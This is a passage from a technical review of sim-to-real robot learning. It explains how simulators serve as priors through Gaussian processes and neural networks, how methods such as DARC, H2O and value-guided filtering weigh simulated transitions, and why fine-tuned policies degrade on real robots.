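Suppose the robot walks at 0.05 metres per second with the first gait it tries. A pessimistic map predicted that speed for every gait. A second map predicted 0.10 for the tested gait and 0.25 for a very different one. If all these predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the pessimistic map is 1.6 times as likely, but its expected improvement is only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the second map. The product of likelihood and expected improvement is about six times as large for the second map, so the robot tries the gait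 with the 0.25 prediction. If that gait also fails, the second map's likelihood will drop sharply.

This resembles the mixture priors from clinical trials, which also shift weight toward whichever component predicted the data better. But here the robot is choosing an experiment, so an optimistic map that turns out to be wrong wastes one trial, whereas a pessimistic one could stop the search. A related effect occurs with a single prior. Pautrat and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constant prediction that was too high led to excessive exploration, while one that was too low made the search settle on early results.

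In a simulated reaching task with ten priors, the combined rule brought the arm within 15 centimetres of its target after 7 or 8 attempts. Choosing priors at random or using none took more than 20 attempts. On simulated stairs, the combined rule also beat a search that used a single map made for exactly those stairs. The combined rule had five maps for those stairs to choose from, which makes the result less surprising.

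The advantage is less clear when no map matches the damage. In simulation, choosing among maps for other kinds of damage did no better than using the intact robot's map. On a real six-legged robot with a shortened rear leg, which no map covered, choosing among maps led to faster gaits than using the intact map, but each method had only five runs. It also did better with a missing rear leg, which some of the maps covered.

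### Correcting the dynamics instead of the score

A map of scores applies to only one task, so scores for walking straight don't help when the robot has to turn. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) avoid this in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* by storing where each gait takes the robot in simulation. A Gaussian process corrects these displacements, and a planner combines the gaits into a route. If a gait that should go straight now veers right, the planner can use it for right turns.

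A model can also correct the simulator's dynamics. Its input is the robot's full state and action, and its output is the change in state over one time step, with a separate Gaussian process correcting each component of the state. The learner can then simulate complete attempts with the corrected model and search for any policy, including ones not stored in advance.

Cutler and How's PILCO with priors was an early version of this. PILCO first learns the task in the simulator, and the Gaussian process it fits to the simulated data, rather than the simulator itself, becomes the mean function for the real robot. In *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics*, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017) see this first step as the main limitation, because the speed-up depends on PILCO solving the task in simulation.

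They built on Black-DROPS. Like PILCO, it alternates between learning a dynamics model and using that model to search for a policy. PILCO calculates the expected return with formulas that restrict the form of the policy and the reward. Black-DROPS instead runs many random attempts in the model and uses a general-purpose optimizer to compare the results. It can therefore use the simulator as the mean function, even if the simulator is a program that returns only numbers.

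### Fitting the parameters and the residual together

A fixed simulator with a residual correction handles the sticky patch fairly well, but not a wrong friction coefficient. Fitting the friction coefficient corrects a wrong coefficient but doesn't account for the patch. After the 30-centimetre push, the fitted simulator would predict a distance of 120 centimetres at 3.0 metres per second. That is right if the wrong coefficient caused the shortfall, but 25 centimetres too low if the patch did.

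Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret fit both at once. Their model of the next state $x_{t+1}$, given the current state $x_t$ and action $u_t$, is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + M(x_t,u_t,\theta) + f(x_t,u_t) + w$$

where $\theta$ stands for the simulator's adjustable parameters, $f$ is a Gaussian process for whatever the simulator cannot capture, and $w$ is noise. For each setting of $\theta$ that the program tries, it finds the best kernel settings and records how probable the real data are. The logarithm of that probability for one output is, apart from a constant,

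$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top}K^{-1}r - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K|, \qquad r = y - M(X,\theta)$$

with the noise included in $K$. The first term penalizes residuals $r$ that are large compared with the expected gap. The second penalizes a gap so flexible that it could explain almost anything. The result is a preference for correcting an error through $\theta$ when a parameter can explain it, and through $f$ when none can.

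Suppose a second push sends the puck off at 3.0 metres per second. If it slides 120 centimetres, a friction coefficient of 0.38 explains both pushes and leaves no residual. If it slides 145 centimetres, no single coefficient explains both. With the same kernel as before, the best-fitting coefficient is then about 0.32, and the residual accounts for most of the shortfall at the lower speed. The true coefficient in that case is still 0.3, so the fit has attributed part of the patch's effect to the friction coefficient. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term has the same problem.

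Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret compared the options on a simulated two-link arm that had to swing up and balance with a motor at only one joint. They tried four incorrect simulators, with 30 runs for each combination. Three simulators had errors only in adjustable masses and lengths, and fitting these parameters alone worked very well. The fourth lacked friction, which no parameter could add, and fitting the parameters alone did badly. Keeping the simulator fixed and adding a residual worked well when the simulator's errors were moderate, but less well when one link was half its true length. Fitting both the parameters and the residual solved the task in every case, at least as fast as any alternative. Without a simulator, neither Black-DROPS nor PILCO solved the task within 65 seconds of interaction.

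PILCO with priors did worse than Black-DROPS with a fixed simulator in every case, and did not always beat Black-DROPS with no simulator. Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret attribute this partly to PILCO's more local search and to its prior only approximating the simulator. PILCO's policy also had 1,400 parameters, compared with 81 for the neural network in Black-DROPS. Because the algorithms differ in these other ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

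They also tested the combined method on a real six-legged robot. The simulator assumed perfect motors with unlimited torque, and its one adjustable parameter was which leg, if any, was missing. After losing a rear leg, the robot learned to walk effectively in 16 to 30 seconds of interaction. By the eighth attempt it walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for Intelligent Trial & Error. This was a favourable test, because one setting of the simulator matched the damage. On the intact robot, where the residual had to supply most of the correction to the simulator, the method reached about 0.22 metres per second in under 30 seconds, while Intelligent Trial & Error hardly improved on its first gait. Each result comes from five runs.

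To predict a long attempt, the program feeds each corrected state back into the simulator. A state that is possible in reality may be impossible in the simulator, for example because a foot ends up slightly inside the simulated floor. Such states crashed the simulator a few times on this robot, and Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret suggest using the simulator only as a reference in future.

### A simulator as a prior over neural networks

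SimPEL, the method that Treven and colleagues used to park the toy car, does this. The final model is a set of neural networks, and the simulator only influences their training. Neural networks cope better than Gaussian processes with large amounts of data, but a prior on their weights is very hard to choose, because no one knows what a particular weight implies about a car. Treven and colleagues therefore place the prior on the functions that the networks compute:

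$$h(x) = M(x,\theta) + \delta(x), \qquad \theta \sim p(\theta), \quad \delta \sim \mathcal{GP}(0,k)$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the simulator and reality. Training repeats four steps:

1. Select a set of states and actions, including all those in the real data and others drawn at random from the whole range.
2. Draw many values of $\theta$, run the simulator at the selected points with each, and add a random gap from the Gaussian process.
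3. Calculate the mean and covariance of these predictions, and treat the prior at the selected points as a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
4. Adjust each network so that its outputs become more probable under both this prior and the real data. An extra term pushes the networks apart so that they don't all converge on the same answer.

The networks' average is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty. Where there are real data, the likelihood pulls the networks' predictions toward them. Elsewhere, only the prior constrains the predictions, so they stay close to what the simulator could plausibly produce. Once trained, the networks predict long attempts without running the simulator, so an impossible state can't crash it.

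Unlike a fixed mean function, the covariance in step 3 captures how predictions from simulators with different friction coefficients vary together across speeds. Changing the coefficient changes the sliding distance at every speed, so a real push at one speed also corrects the predictions at distant speeds.

Treven and colleagues tested SimPEL by fitting a wave-shaped curve to two data points, using waves of various sizes and frequencies as the simulator. SimPEL recovered the curve with appropriately narrow uncertainty. A rival method first fitted the simulator's parameters and then trained networks on the remaining error. It predicted the curve about equally well, but its uncertainty away from the data was much too wide because it used the simulator only for the prediction.

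### What the gap's variance and length scale mean

In SimPEL, the variance of the gap determines how much of an error the model attributes to the parameters. Suppose the puck's friction is uncertain, so that the simulated distance has a standard deviation of 9 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second and 36 centimetres at 3.0. The real push again goes 30 centimetres instead of 38. For a push at 3.0 metres per second, the simulator's average prediction is 153 centimetres, and the Gaussian approximation in step 3 gives the following predictions.

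| Standard deviation of the gap (cm) | Predicted distance (cm) | Uncertainty (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123 | 11 |
| 10 | 139 | 29 |
| 30 | 150 | 46 |

If the variance of the gap between simulator and reality is small, only a different friction value can plausibly explain an 8-centimetre error, so the model applies that friction value at high speed too. If the variance is large, the error could easily be specific to conditions near the measurement, so the high-speed prediction hardly changes and remains very uncertain. Choosing a small variance therefore means trusting the simulator's equations, while still letting the data change its parameters a great deal.

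The length scale determines how far from an observation the correction to the simulator extends. A short length scale treats the simulator's errors as local, so each observation corrects only nearby predictions, while a longer one treats them as smooth and systematic. In the first puck example, where friction was fixed, increasing the length scale from 0.5 to 3 metres per second would lower the prediction at 3.0 metres per second from 153 to 146 centimetres and halve its uncertainty to 5 centimetres. The new prediction would be almost exactly right if the error came from the sticky patch, but overconfident if it came from the wrong friction coefficient, because the true distance would then be 120 centimetres.

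Treven and colleagues tested whether the gap term is necessary by leaving it out. They used simple simulators as priors for learning more detailed simulators of a pendulum, a race car, a greenhouse and gene expression in single cells. Without the term, SimPEL did equally well on three of the four. It did worse on the pendulum when data were plentiful, probably because the simple simulator had no friction or air resistance. Without a gap term, the prior gives almost no probability to a pendulum that slows down by itself, so it keeps pulling the networks away from the data.

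An earlier version of the method gave a slightly different result. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap term mattered for the race car as well as the pendulum. Whether a wide range of parameters can make up for a missing gap term thus seems to depend on the set-up. Leaving the term out is riskier, since neither study reported harm from including it.

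Both studies also compared their method with fitting the simulator's parameters alone, which can't correct structural error. The simulator prior gave better predictions on every system, including a real toy car. With little data, Rothfuss and colleagues report improvements of orders of magnitude in the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes wrong predictions, especially confident ones. With more data, their method performed about the same as networks trained without a simulator, which is expected if the prior's influence fades.

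The toy car is a demanding test because the parking manoeuvre involves drifting, but the simulator was a bicycle model whose tyres never slip. The prior still roughly halved the number of real episodes needed, because the bicycle model captures how steering and throttle move a car, which is enough to send it toward the parking space. The networks then learn about drifting from the data collected there.

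The simulator can be even simpler. In *Learning More With Less*, Hoffman, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier version of the method to Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, with an arm mounted on top. They had no access to its built-in controller, so they couldn't simulate the legs accurately. Their prior was a few hand-written equations for how the body and gripper follow velocity commands, with 24 adjustable parameters. The gripper followed moving targets more accurately than with the baseline methods, and learning took less data.

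### Setting the gap in practice

All these methods need a variance and a length scale for the gap, and a few real trials are weak evidence about either. The usual automatic method picks the values that make the data most probable. For the puck, one push that misses the prediction by 8 centimetres gives an estimated gap of 8 centimetres, which is reasonable. But if the first push lands within 2 centimetres of the prediction, measurement noise alone explains the difference, and the estimated gap is zero. The model would then treat the simulator as perfect at every speed. Setting a minimum gap, based on the errors in earlier predictions, would prevent this.

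Cully and colleagues chose their length scale by testing values on damaged simulated robots. At 0.2, trying one gait did not change the predictions for any other gait in the map. At 0.4 it changed 10% of them, and at 0.8 it changed 80%. With short length scales, the robot rarely finished within 20 trials because it had to test each type of gait separately. With long ones, it finished quickly but could dismiss a good gait because a slightly similar one had failed. They chose 0.4. Raising the length scale from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the median speed only from 0.25 to 0.22 metres per second, so the exact setting mainly affected the number of trials. Choosing the length scale in simulation uses no real trials, but it works only if the simulated damage resembles real damage.

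High-dimensional problems make the gap harder to learn. Testing two values in each of the map's six dimensions takes 64 trials, but doing the same for the 48 state variables and 18 motor commands of the six-legged robot would take about $7 \times 10^{19}$. Almost every input is therefore far from the data, where the model's prediction is the same as the simulator's. Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret put the practical limit for learning dynamics without a simulator at 10 to 15 dimensions of state and action combined. Their method can handle more because the simulator already provides most of the prediction, and because the robot needs accurate predictions only for the states its policy visits, where each new attempt adds data.

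SimPEL also simplifies the prior in two ways that can lose information. First, it treats each component of the next state separately, so the car's speed and heading can be explained by different friction coefficients, whereas Black-DROPS uses one set of parameters to explain everything. Second, it approximates the prior with a Gaussian distribution, which blurs together distinct possibilities the simulator allows, such as an intact leg and a broken one. In a test with two distinct possibilities, the Gaussian version found only one. A more flexible approximation found both but took longer to compute. Treven and colleagues used the Gaussian version in all their main experiments because it worked well enough.

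The most serious problem is overconfidence far from the data. The formula for $\sigma^2(x)$ depends on the inputs that engineers have tested but not on the results. If the kernel settings stay fixed, a push that misses the prediction by 80 centimetres reduces the uncertainty as much as one that misses by 1 centimetre. Far from the data, the uncertainty is always $\kappa$, however large the simulator's error is there. Policy search makes this worse because it favours inputs where the simulator overestimates performance.

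Refitting the kernel after each trial helps, since a large prediction error then increases $\kappa$. It also helps to allow for a larger gap where the simulator is likely to be less accurate. In the puck example, engineers could set the standard deviation at 26% of the predicted distance, which is still 10 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second but 40 centimetres at 3.0. If the real friction coefficient is 0.38, the prediction of 153 centimetres will still be 33 centimetres too high, but the error will now be less than one standard deviation.

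## Can an algorithm tell which simulated experiences to trust?

Engineers can allow a larger gap for faster pushes only if they know in advance where the simulator is less accurate. An algorithm can try to learn this from data, one transition (a single recorded step) at a time. For example, a simulator may predict almost every transition of a robot arm correctly while the gripper moves freely, but get most of them wrong once it touches something. An algorithm that could detect this difference would learn from the free motion and give less weight to transitions that involve contact.

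### Penalizing unrealistic transitions

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) introduced DARC, which trains a policy in the simulator but changes the reward so that transitions unlikely to happen in reality cost something. The derivation starts from a target distribution over attempts, which favours attempts that are both physically realistic and well rewarded:

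$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

In the simulator, a policy $\pi$ generates attempts with a distribution $q(\tau)$, in which each step contributes a factor $p_{\text{sim}}$ from the simulator's physics and a factor $\pi$ from the policy. Bringing $q$ as close as possible to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, means maximizing the average of $\log p - \log q$. The starting state cancels, which leaves

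$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \log p_{\text{real}} - \log p_{\text{sim}} - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last term rewards the policy for varying its actions, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. The only new term is the correction $\Delta r = \log p_{\text{real}} - \log p_{\text{sim}}$, which DARC adds to the reward at every step.

Calculating the two probabilities separately would take a dynamics model of each system, but DARC needs only their ratio. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a transition came from the real system or the simulator. One sees the state, the action and the next state $s'$, while the other sees only the state and action. By Bayes' theorem,

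$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')}{P(\text{sim} \mid s,a,s')} = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)} \times \frac{P(\text{real} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{sim} \mid s,a)}$$

so the correction is the log odds from the first classifier minus the log odds from the second.

| "Real" with the next state | "Real" without it | $p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{sim}}$ | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
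| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | +1.39 |

In the second row, the next state is four times as likely in the simulator as in reality, so the policy receives a penalty of 1.39 for reaching it. In the third row, the transition probably came from the simulator, but only because that situation is more common in the simulator data. The next state adds no further evidence, so the policy receives no penalty. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, DARC did considerably worse.

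The DARC experiments used simulated robots, with a second simulation that had a disabled joint or an added obstacle serving as the "real" system. The policy took ten simulated steps for each real one, and the real data trained only the classifiers. On three of four tasks, DARC did at least as well as a learner trained directly on the real system, using a fifth to a tenth of the real experience. In one run, the correction was computed but not applied for the first 100,000 steps. Its average fell steadily because the policy was learning to rely on the joint that was disabled in the "real" system. Once the correction was applied, the policy stopped relying on that joint, and the average returned to zero after about a million steps.

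DARC therefore directly discourages policies from exploiting simulator errors, but it helps much less with actions that the simulator underrates. The correction's average over simulated outcomes equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two systems, so that average can never be positive. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' combination lock, staying until the last step succeeds 25% of the time in the simulator and 75% in reality. The correction is +1.10 for a success and −1.10 for a failure, which averages −0.55 at the simulator's 25% success rate. DARC would score that last step at 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30, although its real value is 0.75. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for DARC, but it excludes such cases by assuming that the best real policy would earn a similar return in the simulator.

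### Reweighting simulated errors

H2O, which Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, trains on a fixed set of real data together with fresh simulated data. A critic learns by comparing its estimate $Q$ for a state and action with a target $y$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the simulator supplies the wrong next state, the target is wrong too. H2O uses the same pair of classifiers as DARC to reweight these errors:

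$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[(Q-y)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{sim}}}\,(Q-y)^2\right]$$

Reweighting gives a simulated transition with a DARC correction of −1.39 a quarter of its usual weight. In the lock, simulated successes get three times their usual weight and failures get a third, so the critic learns the correct value of 0.75. Reweighting can therefore raise the value of an underrated action as well as lower the value of an overrated one, if the classifiers have seen enough real data from the last step.

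H2O also adds a term that lowers the critic's estimates for simulated states and actions, most strongly where the estimated dynamics gap is largest, and raises its estimates for the real data. Niu and colleagues show that this works roughly like adjusting the reward, with a penalty where the gap is large or real data are rare and a bonus where real data are plentiful.

They first tested H2O on a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. The standard version served as reality, and the simulator had either twice the gravity, 0.3 times the friction, or random noise in the joints. The "medium" real data came from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" data also included an expert's attempts. The table gives average returns.

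| Real data | Simulator error | Simulator only | Real data only | DARC | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Gravity | 4,513 | 6,066 | 5,011 | 7,085 |
| Medium | Friction | 2,684 | 6,066 | 6,113 | 6,848 |
| Medium | Joint noise | 4,137 | 6,066 | 5,484 | 7,212 |
| Medium-expert | Gravity | 4,513 | 3,748 | 4,759 | 4,707 |
| Medium-expert | Friction | 2,684 | 3,748 | 9,038 | 6,745 |
| Medium-expert | Joint noise | 4,137 | 3,748 | 5,288 | 5,280 |

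H2O ranked first in all three medium rows and in three rows with another mediocre dataset, but in none of the medium-expert rows. Adding expert data lowered the returns of both H2O and the method that used only real data.

Most of H2O's advantage seems to come from the reweighting. In one of the gravity tests, the full method had a return of 6,813. Penalizing all simulated data equally gave 6,675, a difference within the variation between runs, and removing the penalty gave 6,501. Removing the reweighting reduced the return to 4,721, below the 5,774 from real data alone, so using the simulator without correcting for its errors was worse than not using it.

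Niu and colleagues also ran H2O on a real two-wheeled balancing robot. Their simulator did not account for the motors' failure to respond to small commands, and it modelled sliding friction poorly. The real dataset contained 100,000 transitions recorded under human control. When told to stand still, the robot was steady after 11 seconds with H2O, but with the policy trained only on real data it had hit the ground and lost control by 12 seconds. When told to drive at 0.2 metres per second, it kept close to that speed with H2O and went nearly twice as fast with the real-data policy. With the simulator-only and DARC policies, the robot fell almost at once in both tasks.

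This is useful evidence from real hardware, but the setting suits classifiers. The robot's state is only four numbers and its action is one, so 100,000 transitions can cover much of the relevant range. The same number of transitions would leave far more gaps for an arm with dozens of state variables.

### When different outcomes are equally good

Both methods measure how easily a classifier can tell the two systems apart, which can be a poor guide to whether the difference matters. Suppose a puck's next position has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both systems, and the average positions differ by $d$. The average DARC correction is then $-d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With 1 millimetre of noise and a 3-millimetre difference, the correction is −4.5, a larger penalty than the puck task gives for four extra steps. But if the puck is well inside the 7-centimetre target zone in both systems,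 the difference has no effect on the task.

The reverse can happen at the edge of the table, where a small correction can accompany a large error in return. If the simulated puck stops on average exactly at the edge and the real one stops 1 millimetre beyond it, with noise of 3 millimetres, the average correction is only −0.06. But the chance of falling is 50% in simulation and 63% in reality. If a fall reduces the return by 50 units, the expected return of that push is 6.5 units too high in simulation.

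Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, compare the values of the next states instead. They prove that for any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \geq J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}V(s')\right|\,\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s')$ is the policy's real value from the next state. The outer average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound ignores any error that leads to an equally good state.

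Their method, value-guided data filtering, applies the idea as follows:

1. Train several dynamics models on the real data.
2. For each simulated transition, use every model to predict where the real system would have gone from the same state with the same action.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of each predicted state, and fit a Gaussian distribution to these values.
4. Calculate how likely the value of the simulated next state is under that distribution.
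5. Keep the most likely 25% of each batch of simulated transitions, and train the critic on these together with the real data.

If the models predict values of −30, give or take 2, a simulated next state worth −31 will probably pass and one worth −40 will not, however similar the two states look.

In a small grid world, DARC left the agent stuck in a room because the actions that led out of it had different results in the two systems. Value-guided filtering kept those transitions because the resulting states were about equally valuable, and the agent reached its goal.

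Xu and colleagues then tested filtering on eight tasks, using four simulated robots with broken joints or altered limbs. The learner had 100,000 real transitions and a million simulated ones. At the puck-pushing arm's rate of 25 a second, the real transitions would take a little over an hour to collect. In four of the eight tasks, filtering matched or beat a policy trained on a million real transitions. DARC was competitive in only two of the four environments. Continuing to train the simulator policy on the real data beat filtering in two tasks. Keeping every simulated transition worked exceptionally well for the broken joints but failed when the limbs had changed shape.

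They also adapted the method to a fixed set of simulated data and compared it with H2O. Filtering performed better on four of the six tasks. H2O was designed for the opposite arrangement, with fixed real data and a live simulator, so the comparison somewhat favours filtering.

Unlike DARC, value-guided filtering needs a dynamics model of the real system. It also judges simulated data with a critic trained partly on simulated data, so an error in the critic can make a bad transition look harmless. The filter always keeps 25% of the simulated data, even if all of it is wrong or all of it is right. Xu and colleagues leave tests on a real robot to future work.

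### Too little real data where it matters

A classifier can recognize unrealistic contact only if its training data includes real contact. In a region with no real data, both DARC classifiers will label transitions as simulated with high confidence, and the correction depends on the difference between two nearly meaningless numbers. If the first classifier gives a 0.1% probability of "real" and the second gives 1%, the correction is −2.3. If those probabilities are swapped, the correction is +2.3, and the policy gets a bonus for entering a region where nobody has checked the simulator.

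The problem can persist in very large datasets. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) used a later version of H2O to decide how long buses should wait at stops. A detailed traffic simulation stood in for reality, and a simpler one served as the simulator. On the training data, the classifier given the next state ranked a random "real" transition above a random simulated one 95% of the time. On new trajectories it did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every simulated transition a weight of one, and they do not attribute any of their results to the classifiers.

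The roughly 3.3 million "real" transitions came from only 30 combinations of demand and random conditions, so the classifier probably learned to recognize those conditions instead of the difference in dynamics. For deciding which simulated experiences to trust, the number of independent situations matters more than the number of transitions, as it does with correlated robot trials.

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each cluster of similar transitions, which should help when a simulator is accurate in one region and wrong in another. The clusters it examines contain between 59 and 251 real transitions each. It cites small training losses as evidence that these classifiers are stable, but the bus classifier also looked excellent on its training data. Testing the classifiers on whole trajectories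 held out from training is a much better check and only requires setting some data aside.

The policy can also prevent the classifiers from improving. DARC collects its real data with the current policy, so if the classifiers wrongly penalize an action, the policy may avoid it and never collect the data that would correct them, as with the underrated grasp that the robot never tried. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) instead encourages the policy to explore where the estimated gap is large. That would correct mistaken penalties, but on a physical robot it means deliberately trying the actions whose results are hardest to predict.

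### When the two systems barely overlap

Weights based on $p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{sim}}$ become unstable when the systems differ a lot, because a few transitions get enormous weights and the rest get almost none. In the Gaussian example, reweighting multiplies the effective sample size by $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$. This factor is 37% when the difference is one standard deviation. When it is three, a million simulated transitions have an effective sample size of about 120. Small differences in many variables have the same effect. If each of 20 state variables is off by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size of a million transitions is about 6,700. In the bus study, the weights would have left about 6% of the data.

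Eysenbach and colleagues found that such weights performed poorly, which is one reason DARC uses the logarithm. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) truncates the ratio for stability, and Xu and colleagues limited it to between 0.0001 and 1 in the version they used for comparison. But truncation can distort value estimates. With an upper limit of 1, simulated successes in the lock would no longer count three times, so the critic would estimate the value of staying at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

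Weighting simulated transitions can't help if a real outcome never occurs in the simulator. For example, if a robot arm's gripper sometimes sticks to objects in reality but never in simulation, the arm can't learn about sticking from the simulator. This is the problem of a misspecified prior at the level of a single transition. DARC's theory excludes this case by assuming that every transition possible in reality is also possible in simulation. The assumption isn't always necessary in practice, since DARC still did well when the robot could bounce off an obstacle that existed only in the real system.

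Another option is to correct the simulated transitions. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) includes a method that corrects the simulator's predicted next state with a learned residual. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generative model to turn simulated transitions into realistic ones. A correction method can produce outcomes that the simulator never does, but it has to learn them from the real data.

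### How the methods compare

Researchers in this area usually test their own methods on tasks they designed themselves. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a common benchmark with changes in friction, gravity, joints, body shape and maze layout. In its main comparison, each method gets a million simulated steps and 100,000 "real" ones, and no method was best on every task. PAR, which penalizes transitions according to how differently a neural network represents them in the two systems, was best at locomotion but failed at controlling a dexterous hand. Value-guided filtering did about as well as PAR at locomotion and also failed with the hand, possibly because a hand's dynamics are hard to model. Only DARC and a simple reweighting method did comparatively well with the hand, although reweighting was often worse than DARC overall. Every method failed in the mazes.

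Ordinary reinforcement learning on a plain mixture of simulated and real data often did well, sometimes better than the specialized methods, which is the most awkward result for this approach. Lyu and colleagues mostly used one group of settings for each method, so careful tuning might change the ranking. But a team with little real data would also have to manage without much tuning. A trust estimate therefore needs to outperform a plain mixture to be worth using.

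Recent methods combine the earlier ideas. Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *DADiff*, train a neural network on real transitions to recognize random noise added to the next state. They then add noise to simulated next states and judge a transition less realistic the worse the network recognizes the noise. They use this score as either a penalty or a filter, because they found that each works better on different tasks. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) requires a transition to match reality in both its dynamics and its value. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) extends filtering to data from several different simulators. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses simulated results to reduce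 the variance of estimates from real data, without judging individual transitions.

Most of this evidence still comes from tests in which one simulation stands in for reality. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses 5,000 transitions per task from simulated robots with altered bodies, joints or friction. Engineers usually change one thing at a time in such tests, but a real robot differs from its simulator in friction, delay, motors and sensors at once.

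Theory also suggests that results will be mixed. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that learning from data with shifted dynamics is hard in general, and shows a guaranteed reduction in the real data needed only when the learner has additional prior information. Engineers often have such information. If they know that a simulator is accurate until the gripper touches something, they can trust its free motion from the start and use their real trials to learn about contact.

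## What happens when a simulator-trained policy keeps learning on a real robot?

The simplest way to learn about contact from real trials is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the simulator-trained policy on real data. Performance often drops at first, even though the policy can already do most of the task. Sometimes the policy loses what it learned in simulation and never recovers it.

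### How a working policy falls apart

Most fine-tuning methods alternate between two kinds of update, both of which use transitions from the replay buffer. A critic update moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward its target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy would take in the next state $s'$. A policy update then changes the policy to favour actions with higher estimates.

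When the robot first runs, the critic's estimates still describe the simulator. Suppose a car has to stop in a parking space, and the policy chooses how far ahead to brake. The real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Braking distance | Critic's estimate from simulation | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 9 | 2 |
| 1.0 m | 10 | 3 |
| 1.5 m | 8 | 6 |
| 2.0 m | 7 | 7 |

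The car first brakes 1 metre before the space, because braking there has the highest estimate, and slides past the space. If the critic corrects only this estimate, from 10 to 3, braking even later has the highest estimate, at 9. The policy therefore shifts towards braking later, and the next attempt is worse.

With only four options, the car would find the best one after three bad attempts. A real robot picks from a continuous range of actions many times a second, so there is almost always another action that the critic still overrates. According to As and colleagues, following these overestimates takes the robot into states that the simulated data hardly covered, where the critic is even less accurate. The target for each state also contains the estimate for the next one, so errors in unfamiliar states spread back to familiar ones, in a process researchers call a downward spiral.

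As and colleagues trained a policy to drive a simulated race car, then slightly changed the physics and let it keep learning. With a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, the critic came to overestimate returns in many situations while the car's performance fell. With the researchers' modified settings, most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero.

### Letting the critic catch up

Their main change is to update the policy less often, so that the critic can adapt to the real data between policy updates. Suppose the critic takes $M$ steps before each policy update, and each step leaves a fraction $q$ of its error. As and colleagues compare the actual policy update with the one that a fully adapted critic would have produced. The difference between them is at most

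$$\beta\, C\, q^M E$$

where $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate, $C$ measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic, and $E$ is the critic's error before the $M$ steps. Here "error" means the distance between the critic's parameters and those it would settle on with the current policy and data.

If each critic step leaves 90% of the error, 20 steps leave $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, while updating the policy after every critic step would leave 90%. The benefit depends heavily on $q$, the fraction of error left after each step, which engineers don't know in advance. If each step leaves 99% of the error, 20 steps still leave 82%.

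Lowering the policy's learning rate reduces the limit in direct proportion. In simulated tests, As and colleagues cut the rate by a factor of 30, from 0.0003 to 0.00001. A lower rate also makes the policy change slowly. On the real robots, the critic made 1,250 updates per episode, so a policy that updates once for every 20 critic updates makes only 62. That can be enough when simulation has already produced most of the behaviour, but a policy learning from scratch would need far more.

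The bound is a local approximation that assumes the critic is close enough to its settled values for every step to shrink the error. It measures how far the critic has adapted to the available data, but even a fully adapted critic can be wrong about actions the robot has never tried. The bound explains why slower policy updates should help, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will improve.

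### More than 100 runs on three robots

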